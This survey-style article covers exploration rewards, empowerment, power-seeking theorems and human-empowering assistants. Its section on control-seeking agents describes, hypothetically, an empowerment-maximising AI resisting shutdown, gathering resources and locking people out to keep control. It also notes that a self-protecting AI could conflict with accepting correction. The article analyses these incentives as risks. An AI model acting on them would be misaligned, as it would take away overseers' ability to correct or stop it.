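Suppose one person records the exact temperature every hour and another records it to the nearest ten degrees. Anyone can produce the rounded record from the exact one, but not the reverse, so the exact record is at least as informative for any purpose.

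Viteri and colleagues apply this idea, which they take from the statisticians David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam, to agents that act. The agent is in one of a set of possible worlds, and nobody knows which. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone could use a long enough record from A, along with random numbers, to simulate a record from B of any given length. In every possible world, the probabilities of the simulated records must match those of real records from B as closely as required. If someone could simulate B's records from A's in this way, but not A's from B's, then A explores strictly better.

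A fake's error is the largest difference, across all events and worlds, between an event's probability under the fake and its probability under the genuine record. If a decision's reward lies between 0 and 1, basing the decision on a fake with an error of 0.05 instead of the genuine record lowers the expected reward by at most 0.05.

Viteri and colleagues work out which policies would maximise each reward, not what agents would learn in training. A real agent may never find these policies, and it may learn useful things while trying. AI systems contributed to every stage of the research, including the proofs. The paper comes with versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but this check can't confirm that a formula matches the reward that earlier researchers proposed.

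### An alarm and a display

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent begins with a choice that it can't reverse:

- If it *inspects* the machine, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off for good.
- If it *plays*, it doesn't get this answer, but the display stays on. At every other step the agent's button sets a digit on the display to low or high, and a coin toss sets the colour.

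On the steps in between, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing, regardless of its choice. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so it learns nothing from playing with the display.

Inspecting is strictly better under the criterion. Someone with an inspecting agent's record can simulate a playing agent's record with exactly the right probabilities by copying the alarm observations, choosing digits as the playing agent would and tossing coins for the colours. The reverse isn't possible. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so someone with only a playing agent's record has to guess the missing answer, with an error of at least one half in some world.

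Nevertheless, ideal maximisers of three familiar rewards all play:

| Reward | After inspecting | After choosing to play |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, total over 1,000 steps | At most about 65 | At least about 85 |
| Surprise, at each display step | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, at each display step | 0 bits | 1 bit |

With the count reward, the inspecting agent soon sees almost nothing but a blank, while the playing agent keeps returning to several different symbols. Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policy plays in any run of at least 64 steps. With the surprise reward, the coin toss keeps giving reward indefinitely, as in the noisy-TV problem. The agent makes the same choice for every discount factor between 0 and 1, however patient it is.

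Empowerment fails for a different reason. It gives no reward for the coin toss, which the agent doesn't control, but gives 1 bit each time for the digit, which the agent controls and already knows all about. The alarm shows how much an agent might give up by using empowerment as a reward for exploring.

The criterion is very strict about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, and 1/4, 1/8 and so on to each successive delay. After ten silent alarm steps, a playing agent would put the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025. The agent has lost very little on average, but its error is large because the criterion covers every possible delay, however unlikely. The case against rewarding surprise does not depend on this strictness. If inspection revealed a hidden coin that nothing else ever showed, an agent rewarded for surprise would still prefer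 the display, and it could never learn about the coin by waiting.

Several other rewards fail in even smaller worlds where a single action reveals a hidden fact. In a three-state example, a test takes the agent to one of two rooms depending on the hidden fact, while a random move takes it to either room with equal probability. An agent that maximises the entropy of its visits always chooses the random move, because that spreads its visits over both rooms. DIAYN only requires its skills to be distinguishable from each other. In another example with two skills, at most one can include the informative action, so an agent that picks a skill at random learns the fact at most half the time.

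### Rewards for changes in belief

Information gain, the KL divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, does better. In the alarm example, it favours inspection for any finite number of steps and any discounting. So do other measures of how far beliefs move. The *Brier reward* sums the squared changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds, the *absolute reward* sums the sizes of the changes, and the *Hellinger reward* sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

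Viteri and colleagues separate these four with another example. A world consists of four hidden bits, so there are 16 equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them, one at a time, and the agent can then never learn the fourth. The total rewards without discounting are as follows:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
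| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour the agent that learns less. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds. Under the absolute reward, ruling out half of the remaining worlds always gives a reward of 1, so an agent that does this three times receives 3 but still has two possible worlds left. An agent that identifies the true world in one step receives only 1.88, because the probability of that world rises by 15/16 and the probabilities of the others fall by 15/16 in total. Both rewards measure the change in beliefs at each step, and these changes can add up to more than the direct change from the first beliefs to the last. Information gain avoids this because the expected gains from each step always add up to the expected total reduction in uncertainty.

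The general theorem covers information gain, the Brier reward and any other reward that pays for the rise in a fixed score of the agent's beliefs. The score must be continuous and *strictly convex*, which means that any evidence that can change the agent's beliefs raises the expected score. Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better always earns strictly more in total:

- The list of possible worlds is finite, and so are the numbers of actions and observations.
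- The agent starts by giving every world on the list some probability.
- The total runs over unlimited time without discounting.

Discounting can break the guarantee. Suppose an agent can learn one bit now, or wait ten steps and learn that bit together with another. With γ = 0.9, the two later bits are worth only 0.70 bits now, so the agent takes the single bit and may lose the chance to learn the other.

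With infinitely many worlds, the undiscounted total can fail instead. In the alarm example, every policy eventually gains the same 2 bits, because a playing agent's uncertainty also shrinks towards zero as the silence goes on, so inspecting and playing score the same. Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain still works for some infinite lists, if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite and the list includes every world that its members approach. The alarm example breaks the second condition, because worlds with later and later alarms approach a world where inspection gives the answer "yes" and the alarm never rings, and that world is not on the list.

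Schmidhuber's *compression progress* is a form of learning progress that rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of past data. It doesn't need the list of worlds that makes belief rewards impractical for large networks, but it can fail to favor useful information. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that reveals a hidden fact about the machine and one that gives a random bit. A compressor without information about which button is which can't distinguish the two kinds of record. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ideal compressor of this kind, there is a way to wire the buttons so that one of the best policies under this reward presses the random one. Other policies that press the useful button may do equally well, and whether the same problem arises for compressors that have the list of worlds remains an open question.

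### Planning for 22 sets of worlds

The criterion also leads to a reward, which is 1 minus a weighted average of errors over a list of experiments that the agent might have carried out from the start. Each error measures how badly the agent's record reproduces one of those experiments. With a suitable infinite list, this reward rises with every strict improvement in exploration, even for infinite sets of worlds. Viteri and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can calculate it for every policy that a computer could follow, even with only two simple worlds.

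They therefore tested finite versions in 22 sets of four or eight worlds, with two actions and two observations. A three-step plan has seven decision points, one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. One planner chose the policy whose record reproduced the results of these 128 plans with the smallest average error, and another chose the one with the smallest maximum error. They scored each chosen policy by its largest error over all 32,768 four-step plans.

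The average-error planner beat the Brier reward in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two, though this is less impressive than it sounds. Policies that minimised the maximum error, while keeping the Brier reward at least as high as the average-error policy's, did better than the average-error policies in 15 sets and worse in six. In 21 of those 22 comparisons, neither policy's record could exactly reproduce the other's, so each had learned something the other had missed.

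In another test, each method could choose new policies for longer runs. A set of worlds counted as a success if the record could reproduce six fixed three-step experiments, each with an error of at most 0.02.

| Method | Successes with four steps | Successes with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Visit count | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
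| Brier | 6 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Smallest average error | 4 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Smallest maximum error | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |

The count reward did little better than random actions, and the belief rewards did better than both. The planners based on the criterion pulled ahead only at five steps. All the planners knew the rules of every possible world, so none had to learn from samples.

Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, so the results are suggestive at best. They had fixed the measure of success in advance for an earlier benchmark of ten sets, which scored policies by how well their records could be used to answer yes-or-no questions about the real world. On that benchmark, a planner based on the criterion tied with the Brier reward in five sets and did worse in the other five.

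## Control-seeking agents and rewards for people's control

Resources and safety prepare an agent for many tasks, but they can also make it hard for people to stop the agent. In Crafter, agents rewarded for empowerment gathered materials and killed the zombies that threatened them. This does no harm in a game, but the same reward can put an agent in conflict with people who share its world. Some researchers have therefore tried rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own.

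### Power as a goal and power as a means

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has a direct reason to stay switched on, because its empowerment is zero once it is off. If it would otherwise have 2 bits of empowerment at every step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a shutdown reduces its total discounted reward by 200 bits. It also has a direct reason to gather any resources that expand what it can do.

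A control-seeking agent may also gain by reducing other people's influence. Suppose the agent can turn a lamp on or off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If a person in the room reverses the setting at random 10% of the time, this falls to 0.53 bits, and locking the person out restores the full bit. The agent would lose nothing if it could predict each reversal, so it benefits when people are absent or predictable.

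Agents can also seek power instrumentally, as a means to another goal, even when their reward doesn't include power. According to Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* of 2012, some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In Marvin Minsky's example, an agent that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, turns the whole planet into computing equipment. Setting β, the weight of the intrinsic reward, to zero removes the direct incentive to seek power but not the instrumental one.

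### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into mathematics. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected return from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't change it. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can't leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can move next to either of two states and stay there, POWER is 2/3. With three such states it is 3/4, because the highest of several random numbers tends to be larger when there are more of them.

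POWER can differ between two environments where empowerment is the same. Suppose an agent sets a lamp to red or blue in the morning. In one building it can choose again in the evening, while in another the lamp keeps its morning colour. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether the horizon ends in the morning or the evening. But the agent can have red in the morning and blue in the evening only in the first building, so its POWER is higher there.

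The main theorem concerns symmetry. In a simple example, an agent can go left to one final state or right to a choice of two. It stays in its final state forever, and only its long-run average reward counts. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states, going left is best in two and going right is best in four. For any set of rewards, whenever left is better, swapping its reward with that of a state on the right, using the same state each time, makes right better. Right is therefore best for at least as many arrangements as left.

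Turner and colleagues prove this for any finite environment, including one with randomness, where the outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other with the states relabelled. The proof also requires that neither set of outcomes overlap with the remaining ones. Shutdown is a single final state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could settle in 999 other states instead, and all 1,000 had different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one in 1,000 arrangements of those rewards. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions also favour avoiding the ghosts, even when they are unrelated to the game's score.

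### Why the theorem is not a forecast

Here, "most" means most arrangements of the rewards, with each arrangement counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to write good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

The theorem also describes optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. For example, some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but a person who doesn't know which ticket that is hardly has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore propose a second version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent can actually find. States may rank quite differently under this version.

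Even an optimal agent doesn't always seek POWER. In one example, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3. With independent random rewards, the less powerful state is the better choice two thirds of the time, because going to the other is a detour.

The theorem covers only one agent, so it can't establish that power-seeking comes at people's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that it often would, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why. They expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies, but say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their result is a good answer to the charge that worrying about power-seeking AI merely projects human drives onto machines. How often trained systems seek power is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the rewards and policies that training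 produces.

### Rewarding an assistant for a person's options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, reward an assistant as follows:

assistant's reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers anything that doesn't depend on knowing the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the balance. In the paper's illustration, a robot controls four doors and doesn't know which room a person wants to enter. It should open only two of them, because one of the others is too small for the person and the last leads to a room that an open door already reaches.

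They first tried this with a simulated person walking towards a goal in a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks that only the robot could move. They compared the method with *goal inference*, in which the robot works out the likely goal from the person's movements. When the person started in the centre and the robot had a list of two possible goals that included the right one, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials, in 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. The empowerment method succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

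Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, and the two stayed stuck until time ran out.

Du and colleagues ran a test with people, but exact empowerment took too long to compute, so they replaced it with the spread of final positions in ten random simulations. Twenty participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A "copilot" could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it.

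The bonus made the lander slower and more stable, and participants agreed that this made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said they had less control over the side thrusters. This makes sense because the substitute measured how much the lander's position could vary, regardless of who was steering. The copilot's reward still depended on landing at the flags, so the study shows only that empowerment can help when combined with a task reward.

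### From kitchens to code

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use effective empowerment instead. They estimate it for each of the person's actions, much as Song and colleagues later did for language models. The assistant tries to maximise the discounted sum of these estimates, so it is rewarded for helping the person reach states where they will have more influence later.

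Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, this objective gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards cover all states evenly and that the person tends to choose better actions. The first assumption doesn't hold for people who care far more about some outcomes than others. The same assumption also limited the guarantee linking an agent's own options to its adaptability.

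In the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than random actions. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, where the assistant worked with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. The average scores were as follows:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
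|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to it, although a second pot was nearly full. These results are promising, but no real people took part, and the assistant could see all of the cook's actions.

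Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, brought the idea to programming assistants, which often suggest long blocks of code that start well and then go wrong. If a language model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, the programmer's typing carries little information about the future. An assistant can therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The method works in three steps:

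1. Take a program that a person wrote and cut it at a random point.
2. Find the longest continuation whose total surprise to a language model stays below a threshold.
3. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation.

Suppose the threshold is 1 bit and the model gives the next four pieces of text probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The first three have a total surprise of 0.46 bits, and the fourth would raise the total to 2.78 bits, so the suggestion stops after three.

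In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. This is good evidence that the assistant stops at the right time, but weaker evidence that empowerment explains the result. The method measures how predictable the text is, which relates to empowerment only under further assumptions. For example, a variable name may be hard to predict but matter very little.

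Other researchers test existing assistants for similar qualities. In one part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and an assistant scores well if it helps without revealing it.

### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave other people with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one. To measure such effects, they built 5-by-5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. The user and bystander each walk to their own goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached. The assistant's reward depends only on the user.

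They counted a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random. Each figure comes from 100 random layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
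| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harm was common under both objectives, so the problem isn't specific to empowerment. In the two most capable settings, empowerment caused much less harm than goal inference, and the differences in the other two were not significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so there was less reason to freeze the bystander.

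The assistants also did harm in less obvious ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much. They also depend on the comparison, since an assistant moving boxes at random may free a bystander by accident. The layouts began with boxes around the user, which made help valuable, so the rates would probably differ in a more ordinary setting.

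Yang and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tried it in 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's task reward and raised the bystander's. The sum weights both people equally, which is an arbitrary choice, and with many bystanders the assistant would have to know which actions each of them can take.

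Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a more principled way to combine people's interests. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals and ignores the mistakes people make. They instead take a broad list of possible goals, estimate the discounted probability C that a person would reach each one, and define the person's power as

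I = log₂ Σ C²

They consider 2 a natural choice for the exponent, which favours reliability. Eight goals that each succeed half the time count for as much as two certain ones. The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1. If one of them falls below 1 bit, no gain for the other can bring P back to 1.

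Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI system with this objective would follow orders, accept correction and protect both people and itself from harm. Protecting itself would again be instrumental power-seeking, though on people's behalf, and could conflict with accepting correction. They leave experiments to a companion paper.

### Whether people want more options

Many of the things people value close off other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have far fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from having one. Du and colleagues saw a small version of this problem in Lunar Lander. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing, because a lander in the air can still reach many places.

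Defenders reply that the alternative is to guess what people want, which can go badly wrong. People change their minds, act against their own goals and want things that a designer never listed. The robot that put a block on the goal failed because it acted on a wrong guess, whereas a robot that kept the person's routes open would have moved the block away. Effective empowerment also reduces the problem, because it counts the influence people have through their usual behaviour rather than through everything they could do. But it doesn't remove the problem, because a couple who travel often would still lose influence over where they go.

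The reply is strongest when an assistant has little evidence about the person's goal or when a wrong guess would do serious harm. Du and colleagues' own results favour inferring the goal when the possible goals are few and known, and they suggest combining the two methods. A designer who avoids goal inference must still decide which outcomes count, how far ahead to look and whose empowerment to raise. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an agent that reduces a person's control, and that someone could use such an agent against political opponents.

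## Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

People can correct an agent only if their actions change what it does next. *Plasticity* is the extent to which an agent's observations influence its later actions. Empowerment is the reverse, the extent to which an agent's actions influence its later observations. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure both in bits and prove a limit on how much of the two an agent can have over the same period.

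### Which way the influence runs

Suppose an agent has a left and a right button, and a lamp can light up on the left or on the right. In each round the agent presses a button first and then the lamp lights up. The presses are A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and the lights are O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on. Now compare two cases:

- The lamp follows a fair coin. The agent starts with the left button and then always presses the side that lit up last.
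- The agent chooses each button by tossing a fair coin. The lamp lights up on the side that the agent pressed.

In the first case the lamp influences the agent, and in the second the agent influences the lamp. But over 1,000 rounds, the mutual information between the presses and the lights is nearly the same, at 999 bits in the first case and 1,000 bits in the second. Mutual information doesn't depend on which event came first, so it can't show the direction of influence between an agent and the world.

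*Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, uses the order of events. From actions to observations it is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term asks how much the actions so far help to predict the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations already reveal. The sum runs over all rounds. In the other direction it is

I(O ↪ A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

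where the sum starts at the second round. The hooked arrow marks a delay of one round, because the agent acts before it sees that round's light. The first quantity is the empowerment that the agent actually exercises, and the second is its plasticity.

For the first three rounds, the values in bits are as follows:

| Case | Direction | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
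| Agent copies the lamp | Actions to observations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent copies the lamp | Observations to actions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lamp echoes the agent | Actions to observations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Lamp echoes the agent | Observations to actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copying agent has 2 bits of plasticity rather than 3, because its first press comes before any light and its third light comes after its last press. Nothing it does helps to predict the lamp, so it has no empowerment. When the lamp echoes the agent, each press determines the next light, which gives the agent 3 bits of empowerment. The lights don't influence the presses, which come from the agent's own coin. Without the delay, the formula would count each light as a possible cause of the press just before it and wrongly give the agent 3 bits of plasticity.

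In both cases the two directions add up to the ordinary mutual information, which is 2 bits for the copying agent and 3 for the echoing lamp. James and Peter Massey proved in 2005 that this always holds and called it a conservation law.

### Empowerment for an agent that reacts

The original 2005 definition of empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its actions in advance. Letting the agent react while keeping mutual information would give absurd results, because the copying agent would then have 2 bits of "empowerment" over a lamp that it can't affect. Philippe Capdepuy, in his 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, therefore defined empowerment as

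E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ → O₁, …, Oₙ)

where the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including ways that depend on what it has seen so far.

This definition also counts every observation, while the 2005 formula counts only the last one. When the lamp echoes the agent, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment over three rounds under Capdepuy's definition and 1 bit under the 2005 one. This example shows that the newer definition doesn't reduce to the older one for agents that can't react when there is more than one round, contrary to what Abel and colleagues claim. With the half-working remote control described earlier, the agent has 0.644 bits of empowerment over two steps, twice the one-step value. The earlier figure of 0.558 bits, for an agent that looks at the screen between presses, counted only the final channel.

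Without the maximum, directed information can miss real influence. For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on whenever the temperature falls below 20°C. Anyone who knows the past temperatures knows whether the heating is on, so knowing the thermostat's actions adds nothing to a prediction of the next temperature. The directed information from its actions to the temperature is therefore zero, even though the room would get colder without the heating. The same is true of any agent whose observations fully determine its actions. The maximum avoids this problem because it also covers an agent that switches the heating at random, whose influence on the temperature would be obvious. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel (2025) describes directed information as closely related to causality but less powerful than a full causal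 language.

### Choosing a window of time

Directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both begin at the first step. Someone who wants to know whether an agent has become less adaptable needs to compare different periods, such as the effect of the first hundred observations on the next thousand actions. Abel and colleagues' *generalised directed information* allows any window for the cause, from step a to step b, and any window for the effect, from step c to step d:

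I(X from a to b → Y from c to d) = Σ I(Xₐ, …, X₍b or i₎; Yᵢ | X before a, Y before i)

Here "b or i" means the smaller of the two, so that no cause comes after its effect. The sum runs from the later of a and c to d. When both windows cover the full sequence, the sum equals ordinary directed information.

The formula also conditions on everything X did before the window, so that correlations caused by those earlier values are not counted as influence. For example, if X₁ determines both X₃ and Y₄, a calculation that started at X₂ and ignored X₁ would count the correlation between X₃ and Y₄ as influence.

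Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity in a single environment as the generalised directed information from a window of its observations to a window of its actions. To measure how plastic the agent could be, they take the maximum over a set of environments, just as empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting. Adding environments to the set can never lower this maximum.

The influence can also be split among smaller windows. For example, the copying agent's 2 bits are the sum of 1 bit from the first light to the second press and 1 bit from the second light to the third press.

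Plasticity is zero for an agent that always uses the same action probabilities, follows a timetable, or chooses actions based only on its own earlier actions. A deterministic agent can be plastic, as the copying agent shows. Random exploration can help an agent discover things, but it reduces plasticity while it lasts. If the copying agent pressed a random button 20% of the time, it would match the last light 90% of the time, and each press after the first would contribute 0.53 bits instead of 1.

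### The environment's point of view

In this framework, an agent is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next observation. The two have the same form, so if actions and observations swap names, the agent and environment swap roles.

The directed information from observations to actions is therefore both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment over the agent. Similarly, the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity. The word "mirror" in the paper's title refers to this symmetry. Both equalities follow directly from the definitions.

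Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, who observe only each other's actions, so Alice's plasticity is exactly Bob's empowerment. If Alice has more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, which gives her more ways to influence Bob and lets Bob be more plastic.

Because plasticity mirrors empowerment, an agent's design also can't guarantee either one. An agent has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions, and no plasticity in one that gives it nothing to react to.

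If a person is the only source of an assistant's observations, the person's empowerment over the assistant equals the assistant's plasticity. The person therefore has no control over an assistant that never reacts. High plasticity does not guarantee the person useful control, though, because an assistant that does the opposite of every instruction is as plastic as one that obeys.

### The limit on having both

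Abel and colleagues extend the conservation law to any pair of windows. The agent's empowerment over the pair, plus its plasticity in the opposite direction over the same pair, equals the mutual information between the actions and observations in those windows, given what came before. This mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions or the entropy of the observations. With k actions and l observations in the windows,

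empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of k log₂|A| and l log₂|O|

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. Three rounds with two buttons and two lights allow a total of 3 bits. The agent with the echoing lamp uses all 3 for empowerment and has none left for plasticity.

The formula in the first version of the paper is slightly wrong because it gives the length of a window from a to b as b − a. The window includes both its first and last steps, so the correct length is b − a + 1. With the printed formula, the limit for a single round is 0 bits, but an agent whose lamp echoes one press has 1 bit of empowerment. For three rounds the printed limit is 2 bits, and the agent has 3. Paper Notes' *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, an unofficial summary of the version published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, gives the corrected length. It also describes a small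 test of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a choice between two slot machines. The sum of plasticity and empowerment stayed within the limit, and plasticity was highest without random exploration and zero when every action was random.

Abel and colleagues write that an agent's plasticity strictly determines the empowerment it can achieve. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which only sets an upper limit. For example, an agent with half a bit each of plasticity and empowerment over three rounds could increase both.

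The limit also applies only when both quantities use the same pair of windows, so an agent can alternate between learning and controlling. Suppose the lamp follows a coin for three rounds and the buttons for the next three. An agent that copies the lamp and then presses at random has 2 bits of plasticity in the first half and 3 bits of empowerment in the second. Over all six rounds, its plasticity and empowerment total 5 bits out of a possible 6.

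### A corridor of lights

In the paper's example, a mouse lives in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, numbered 0 to n. Each room has a lever and a light, and the mouse sees only the light in its current room. At each step it can pull the lever or move to a neighbouring room. In room i, pulling the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip sets it. The mouse therefore has no control over the light in room 0 and full control in room n.

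Numbers are easier to work out in a simplified version with five rooms, where the mouse stays in one room and sets the lever to "on" or "off" at each step. The light then follows either the lever or a fair coin. The highest values that any mouse could achieve, in bits per step over a long run, are as follows:

| Room | How often the lever decides | Highest empowerment | Highest plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
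| 0 | Never | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 4 | Always | 1 | 0 |

A mouse gets the highest empowerment by setting the lever at random and the highest plasticity by setting it to match the last light, so it can't maximize both with the same movement.

Abel and colleagues then let the coin's bias change gradually. A mouse that stays in the last room completely controls its light and can never find out that the coin has changed. In room 0, the light depends only on the coin, so the mouse has the best chance of tracking the change. This is the strongest argument for valuing plasticity, because a mouse with full control would be unprepared if the lever stopped working.

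If the coin in room 0 is fair and never changes, a mouse that already knows the odds can learn nothing more there. Its plasticity can still be 1 bit per step for as long as it copies the light, because plasticity counts reactions to pure noise as much as reactions to evidence.

### Why a predictable world allows no plasticity

By this definition, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. The agent's past actions determine everything it has observed, so once those actions are known, the observations can't add any information about what it will do next.

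This is odd, because agents can clearly learn in such environments. In the maze with pits, an agent can find the way out by remembering its falls. Its plasticity is zero throughout, even though its later choices depend on what it has seen. Suppose instead that an agent at a fork follows a sign to the exit. Its plasticity is zero if the sign always points left, but 1 bit if a coin toss before each attempt decides where the exit is and which way the sign points.

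Abel and colleagues reply that a deterministic environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has no alternatives to react to. They compare plasticity to the effect of an *intervention*, a change that an experimenter makes from outside. With no possible interventions, there is no effect to measure. This is consistent, but it makes plasticity depend on which alternatives the researcher includes. The set has to include an environment with some randomness, such as one that picks its maze by chance. Listing several fixed mazes is not enough, because plasticity is zero in each one and so the maximum is also zero.

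They also suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. An agent that remembers only its last five observations can't reconstruct everything that has happened by the seventh step, so the world may look random to it even if it isn't. But if the agent and the world are both deterministic, the whole history is certain in advance, and every mutual information computed from the true probabilities is zero, whatever part of the agent the researcher measures. A measure based on the agent's own uncertain beliefs could avoid this problem, but it would be a different definition.

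A deterministic agent, such as a thermostat, exercises no empowerment, just as a deterministic environment allows no plasticity. The paper's speculation is that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. If both are measured from actual behaviour, a chess program that always chooses the same move in the same position is not an agent, even though it wins games. The speculation is more plausible if empowerment means what the system could do under other rules for choosing its moves.

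### Networks that stop learning

Machine learning researchers usually use "plasticity" in a different sense, to mean a neural network's ability to keep learning. *Loss of plasticity* is the decline of this ability as training continues. Researchers test for it by repeatedly changing the problem, because a network that has lost plasticity can no longer learn the new answers. Abel and colleagues describe two such tests. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) randomly permuted the labels that a network had to learn. Another group moved an agent from one Atari game to another.

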